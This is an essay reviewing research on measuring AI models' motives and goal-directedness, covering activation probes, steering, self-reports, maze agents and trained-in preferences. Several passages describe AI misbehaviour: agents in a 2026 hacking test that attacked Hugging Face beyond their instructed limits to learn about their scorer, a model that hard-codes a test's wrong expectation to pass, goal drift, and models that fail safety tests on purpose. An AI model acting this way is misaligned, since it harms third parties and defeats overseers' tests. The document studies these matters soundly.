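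A low probe reading is also weak evidence that a motive is absent unless the probe can detect that motive when it is present. When the scenario stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the reading for harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for a grudge raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. In a similar scenario about an insurance employee, the model named a hostile motive in its own words in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. After reading about a grudge, the model named one in 55% to 93% of its answers.

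The check for self-interest was less convincing. The probe reading rose to between 0.57 and 0.68 when the scenario stated that Dr Bauer hoped to advance his career. But a sentence about the two doctors competing for a position raised the model's rating by 0.50 and the probe reading by only 0.03. The model responded to the rivalry, so the probe may miss self-interest that a text only implies.

The probe could read information about motives from the model's activations, but adding its weights to the activations during steering hardly changed ratings of intent to harm. In large amounts, the weights stopped the model from answering with a number. Steering worked better with the difference between the average activations for texts stating a motive and for texts stating the opposite. Adding 88% of this difference for intent to harm raised those ratings to the human level. But the effect wasn't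 specific to that motive. Ratings of self-interest also rose almost to the human level, and ratings of concern for others, which were already above the human level, rose further.

### Testing a model's own motivation

Gemma rated Dr Bauer's motives while playing a survey respondent, so none of this is evidence about Gemma's own motives. Even a perfect match between its ratings and its internal representations would only show that it accurately reports how it represents a character.

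To test a model's own motivation, researchers would need examples in which the model is more or less motivated. They can't write these into a text the way they did with Tom's motives, but they could use the model's choices. Suppose a model edits reports and debugs code equally well, but picks debugging nine times out of ten when offered both. Researchers could find several such pairs, train a probe on the model's activations while it works on activities it often or rarely picks, and test the probe on new activities. They would have to match the activities for difficulty, since otherwise the probe might learn to detect easy tasks.

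The probe should also distinguish the model's own preference from that of a fictional programmer who loves debugging. Otherwise, it may only detect enthusiasm in a text. Steering along the probe's direction should change which task the model chooses or how long it keeps working, as well as the rating it gives.

When researchers read the activations also matters. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with probes for the same states. The researchers trained the interest probe on responses from models told to act bored or interested. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters then had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9. They read the probe during the model's previous response and again just before it gave its rating.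 They didn't keep the questions in the conversation, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of interest rose on average while the probe readings fell. Ratings were also only weakly related to probe readings taken in the same turn before the question. Across the four states, where the two were significantly and positively related, these readings explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings. Readings taken after the question explained 13.6% in such cases.

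Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. The shift may therefore have little to do with interest, and could occur because the model is about to write a single digit instead of a paragraph. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that the later reading may partly pick up the rating itself, and that their probes may measure the feeling a response expresses rather than a separate internal state.

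Steering with the probes changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use the information the probes measure when they answer. But a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models' self-ratings were also related to their ratings of the user almost as strongly as to their ratings of "the assistant". A model's rating of its own interest may therefore partly reflect the mood of the whole conversation.

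Wu and Shi took their probe readings only after the question. The timing probably matters less when the question is about a fictional doctor, whose motives the model may not consider until someone asks. But a model's rating of its own motivation should describe its state before the question.

### Maps and plans in a grid world

Researchers can also compare probes with behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It chose worse moves in larger mazes and ones with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

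A useless key affected the model's behaviour. When the maze had a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it collected a key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This association can compete with the given goal, but it is weak evidence that the model wants keys.

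The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to identify what was in each square of the maze. In 11 × 11 mazes, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares, while a small neural network was right for 75.7%. So a linear probe can miss a lot of information, which is another reason to be cautious about the low malice readings in Gemma.

The network recovered the maze with 75% accuracy before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterward. Another probe, which predicted the model's moves, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But it was better at predicting all of the next five moves before reasoning, when it succeeded in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

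A map of the maze recovered from a model's activations could help explain why the model makes wrong moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

I'm not sure the figure shows this. In an open maze, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. Also, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze, but only 82.5% were optimal on the recovered map. The researchers think the second figure is lower because they reduced a blurry map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted more of the moves, but extra positions also make it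 easier for a move to count as right.

Patching didn't settle whether the model uses the map. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect on the model's moves. They changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, and only at certain positions.

### Preferences with a known answer

Self-reports of motivation are normally hard to check because nobody knows the true strength of a model's motivation. Researchers can get round this by training a known preference into a model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes and always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

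Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −40 for ceiling height. One flat scores 0.5 for quiet and 0.9 for height, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.2. Their totals are

80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4

80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.2 = 16

Macbeth picks the second flat, although it is noisier, because he dislikes high ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of choices, without stating how much weight those choices gave each attribute. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations what weights it was using. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, the models' answers had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result.

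The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best human result they cite, about 0.80. The correlations also rose for characters that hadn't appeared in the training on choices, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

These results don't show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose in a certain way might also make it tend to describe that way of choosing. The preferences also belong to characters such as Macbeth, and a model may describe a role better than its own usual behaviour.

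*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes whether a model's report is accurate from whether it comes from the process that produces the model's choices. A report can be accurate without coming from that process, just as a student can get the right answer by copying it from the back of the book.

They trained Qwen3 32B on choices in the same way and tested it at two stages. At the earlier stage, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports. Preferences can therefore govern a model's choices well before the model can describe them, and a questionnaire at the earlier stage would have largely missed them.

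To look for a process shared by choosing and reporting, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much different parts of the newly trained weights contributed to each. They compared 32 accurate and 32 inaccurate versions of the model. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in the accurate versions and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Scores from the two groups overlap, so the test separates the groups better than it separates individual models. All the accurate versions were built on the later stage and the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so longer training might explain part of the difference.

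Reports about behaviour outside such experiments can be much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Predictions about AI assistants in general had a slightly higher correlation (0.16), which suggests that the models had more information about assistants as a group than about themselves.

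Training a model to pursue a goal doesn't guarantee that it can report that goal. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the programs that score models' answers. The model's answers about its objectives were unreliable. As a possible remedy, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models on 770 short conversations in which the assistant truthfully confirms or corrects a factual answer. The aim is to make the models honest about hidden objectives too.

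### What each check can establish

Suppose a model says it would rather debug code than edit reports. Researchers could check this claim in several ways, and the table shows what a positive result would and wouldn't establish.

| Check | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations | The answer is stable | Whether it is true |
| Offer free choices between the tasks | The report predicts what the model chooses | Why the model chooses it |
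| Read a probe before the question | The activations contain a signal that matches the report | Whether the model uses the signal |
| Steer along the signal | The signal affects choices or reports | Whether the signal is specific to this preference |
| Train in a known preference | The model can report that preference accurately | Whether its other reports are accurate |
| Compare the weights behind choices and reports | Both rely partly on the same weights | Whether the report is accurate in every detail |

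Nahum and colleagues' motivation ratings did well on the stability check, which is the easiest to pass. I would give the most weight to evidence that steering changes choices and reports together. If steering made the model choose debugging more often and also report a stronger preference for it, the same signal would probably influence both. If only the report changed, the signal would affect how the model talks about debugging but not whether it chooses it.

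## What would a motivation score say about the goals a model pursues?

A model with a high motivation score may have no goal of its own, or it may have one that nobody has noticed. It is hard to tell which, partly because "the model has a goal" can mean at least four things, and most existing tests provide evidence about only two of them.

### Four claims about a model's goals

Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to maintain its appointment software. Someone who says that the model "wants to fix bugs" could be making any of these claims:

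- The model tries hard at a given goal. When the hospital asks it to fix a bug, it makes full use of its skills.
- The model favours some tasks. When it can choose between fixing bugs and writing documentation, it usually fixes bugs.
- The model keeps a goal across situations. It still fixes bugs properly after eight hours of work, in unfamiliar code, or when an email offers it an easier job.
- The model has a goal of its own that it would pursue against instructions. It keeps changing the code after the hospital has told it to stop.

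Everitt and colleagues' measure bears directly on whether a model tries hard, but it has covered little beyond stacking blocks.

Free choices are better evidence of task preferences than ratings, but most studies offer them in only one setting. A model that prefers bug fixing should choose it both from a list and when dividing up work with another agent.

To test whether a model keeps a goal, researchers need several situations where that goal matters. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses three games, about a common fund, a shared risk and a shared resource. The models played with 24 preference profiles in their prompts. The researchers used the models' moves to estimate how much weight the models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They estimated the models' planning errors and habits at the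 same time, because a model that plans only one round ahead can look selfish when it isn't.

Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with 15 standard instruments didn't do so consistently. But the prompts assigned the priorities, so this is evidence that models can carry an assigned priority into a new game, not that they have priorities of their own.

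Nobody has a comparable measure for a goal that a model would pursue against instructions. Ratings, free choices and effort tests don't include an order to stop, so they can't show whether the model would obey one. Researchers would have to put the suspected goal in conflict with the instructions, and the model would have to believe it could achieve the goal. The most important version of this test is too dangerous to run because it would give the model a real chance to do serious harm. Simulations are safer, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one.

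### Two coders with the same scores

Imagine two coding models that both rate their motivation for programming at 85 out of 100, work for 90% of the available time and pass every test in an ordinary benchmark. Coder A is trying to write software that works, while Coder B is trying to pass the tests. As long as the tests are correct, both aims lead to the same code.

Now suppose a test contains a mistake. A customer wants a ticket program that charges children under 12 half price, but the test expects a 12-year-old to pay half. Coder A charges the 12-year-old full price, fails the test and points out the mistake. Coder B adds a line that gives 12-year-olds the discount, and passes.

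The table shows what would happen over 100 tasks if ten of them had a wrong test.

| Result | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test, 90 tasks with a correct test | 90 | 90 |
| Passes the test, 10 tasks with a wrong test | 0 | 10 |
| Program works, 90 tasks with a correct test | 90 | 90 |
| Program works, 10 tasks with a wrong test | 10 | 0 |

If random code scores zero and both coders can score 100, Coder A's goal-directedness measured by test results is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90, and Coder B's is 1.00. If the researcher counts working programs instead, the two scores swap. So a researcher who looks only at test results would rate Coder B as more goal-directed and not learn that its software is worse.

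Even the ten wrong tests leave some doubt, because Coder B may have assumed that the customer had changed the age limit and that the test was up to date. The prompt should therefore state that the written specification overrides the tests. Another model, Coder C, might want to impress whoever reads its code. It would behave like Coder A when it expects a review and like Coder B when it doesn't, so the researchers would also have to vary whether the model expects a review. They need a separate test for each rival aim, and they can only test the aims they think of.

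*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about training in general. Motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results once the model is in use.

One model can also have both aims. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that mostly wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. It proposes satisfying that drive with something easy to provide, so that the AI can concentrate on helping. The same idea could serve as a test. If researchers told both coders that they would get full marks whatever the tests showed, Coder B would have less reason to add the discount, while Coder A would behave as before. The test only works if the models believe the promise.

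### Goals that change outside training or during a run

Researchers described this problem in simpler systems in 2022 and called it goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers didn't intend. In the best-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so a test of skill or effort would not have revealed the problem.

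The maze experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* show something similar. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as a model pursuing only the goal would. Its tendency to go toward keys became visible only in mazes without a door. In mazes with two equally short paths, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when one path had a key and in 75.5% when neither did. With about 100 runs in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

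An agent can also move away from its goal during a single run, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in the prompt and then put them under pressure to pursue a competing one. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but agents now often work for much longer than that.

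Drift can be hard to tell from a change of plan. If the hospital's model stops fixing a bug and starts updating a library, it may have lost track of the bug, or the fix may require the new library. Restating the goal halfway through could help distinguish the two. If the model then returns to the bug, it had probably lost track of it. If it keeps updating the library, the update may be a step towards the fix, or the model may be pursuing a different goal.

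### Motives inferred from records

Psychological scales use the same questions for everyone, whereas a detective might use letters and bank statements to work out why a particular person committed a crime. Investigators had a chance to try the detective's approach on AI agents after July 2026, when about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to mainly want information about the program that would score the test, rather than the test's answers.

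METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

Part of the evidence is that the agents still lacked a way to get past the scorer. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. Many agents had concluded that their own task was impossible, which left no legitimate solution to look for. They had found another way to produce the proof, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it.

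The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in what they already had. Their reasoning suggests that they cared about passing but were mistaken about what it required. Someone who saw only that they kept working after they had a passing answer might conclude that they didn't care about passing.

METR also had AI systems label the reasons agents gave for joining the attack. The table covers the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

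| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons overlap so much that the counts barely separate them. METR's judgement therefore depends more on a second set of labels, in which each agent has one main reason. That reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully, and warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that looked for other agents' records might have wanted an answer or a clue to how the scorer worked.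 Agents also often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and just hoped to find something interesting.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack used the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

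The transcripts have an advantage over questionnaires because the agents wrote their reasoning while they worked, not in answer to a question about themselves. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on this text, so the agents had less opportunity to learn to make it look good. Their reasoning can still leave out what drove an action.

A reader commenting on one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task and influencing the scorer was a useful way to do it. This would make them similar to Coder B. It would also explain why their early messages were mostly about valid solutions and later ones mostly about tricking the scorer. Agents that wanted to pass all along could have changed their methods once they decided the task was impossible, even though the change looks like goal drift.

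However, the agents also had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another called the activity malicious and did not join. The agents that joined pursued a goal from their instructions but ignored the limits that came with it. This is evidence that a model may break rules to reach a goal it was given, which is different from having a hidden goal of its own.

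Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own remaining chance of passing so they could get information for the others. Several of them thought they had already lost that chance, and they may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation didn't cover how training had led to the attack.

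Researchers could test METR's judgement more directly by giving similar agents an impossible task in a sealed copy of the environment and telling half of them exactly how the scorer works. If the original agents attacked because they wanted this information, the agents that were given it should show less interest in other systems than the rest. Psychological scales are also easy to repeat, unlike incidents, but they have nothing at stake and don't involve the real decisions that incidents do.

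### Goal-directedness and safety

Everitt and colleagues say an AI would use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal only if it is excessively goal-directed. Harmful means often take planning and persistence, and an agent that stops at the first obstacle is unlikely to carry them out. The researchers also point out that many ethical principles require people to pursue their goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

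About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. An agent that gave up on an impossible task would get a low persistence score, but it would also have no reason to look for a way around the scorer. But the 95% doesn't show that persistence caused the attack, because METR's report doesn't give how many agents OpenAI started with each model.

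A highly goal-directed model causes harm only if it also has the ability, the opportunity, and a goal that harmful means would serve. A goal can also include limits. If a researcher scores a sales agent only on the money it makes, fraud raises its goal-directedness score. If the researcher subtracts more for each fraud than the fraud earns, an honest agent can get the highest score. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of these agents they would be hiring.

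A low score does not show that a model is safe either, since a model that neglects its work to pursue something else would also score low. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a model with misaligned goals might also fail a safety test on purpose if that served its goals. A model with no such goals can still do harm through carelessness, for example by checking only half of the hospital's appointments after an update.

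### Does a model have goals at all?

All of these comparisons assume that it makes sense to attribute goals to a model. Interpretationists think it often does. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. One reason to accept this view is that we judge other people's goals in much the same way, since we can't observe those directly either. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether beliefs and desires move a model to reply as they move us. He finds that treating models as if they had beliefs and desires helps considerably in predicting their behaviour, but that it seems implausible both to say that they have communicative desires and to deny it.

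Critics can reply that it is too easy to find a good explanation. The coders' ordinary benchmark results fit "wants working software" and "wants to pass tests" equally well. Interpretationists can answer that the explanation must also cover what the coders would do in other situations, including those where a test is wrong. If two goals would lead to the same behavior in every possible situation, interpretationists may say that the goals don't differ.

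*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) looks at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a model are too fragile to settle the question, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The maze study argues that behaviour alone isn't enough. Both can be right, because a probe that detects "passing tests" in Coder B would mean little if Coder B never acted on it, and a single act could have several explanations.

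Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "I want to fix bugs" isn't reporting anything, even inaccurately. That would undermine questionnaires more than behavioural tests, because Coder B would still give 12-year-olds the discount whether or not its words mean anything.

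According to the role-play view of Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a language model plays characters, and the goals belong to the character. This would explain why ChatGPT's self-efficacy score changed with its role. However, developers train an assistant to play mostly one character, and its actions can have real effects. For example, a model playing a thief could move real money if it had access to a bank account.

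In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies, like print, markets and bureaucracies, than as intelligent agents. These technologies let people use what others have written and learned. On this view, a model can describe ambition well without having any.

Lederman and Mahowald defend a related idea, that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from human writing. But they see a problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing, since no human text could have given the name its meaning. A possible example comes from the Hugging Face incident, where one agent named itself PHASEONE10841 and other agents then used the name to address it. The natural explanation is that the agent intended the name to refer to itself. A defender of the technology view could reply that the agent made the name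 from the label of its task, following a human convention. Even if a model is a social technology, we can still ask what its behaviour aims at, since a bureaucracy can pursue an aim that none of its clerks chose.

Another approach is to predict motives from training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that we should expect AIs to have motives that lead to behaviour which gets those motives selected. Suppose tests decide the reward, and one training task in ten has a wrong test. Over 100 tasks, Coder B's aim earns 100 rewards and Coder A's earns 90, so training favours Coder B. Developers can make such a prediction before they have a finished model to question.

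If every test is correct, though, both aims earn the same reward, and selection favors neither. An AI that behaves well only to gain power later would earn that reward too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that some AIs may keep learning after release, so selection would continue after training. For the two coders, at least, developers could start by counting the wrong tests in the training set, which would indicate how strongly training rewards Coder B's aim over Coder A's.
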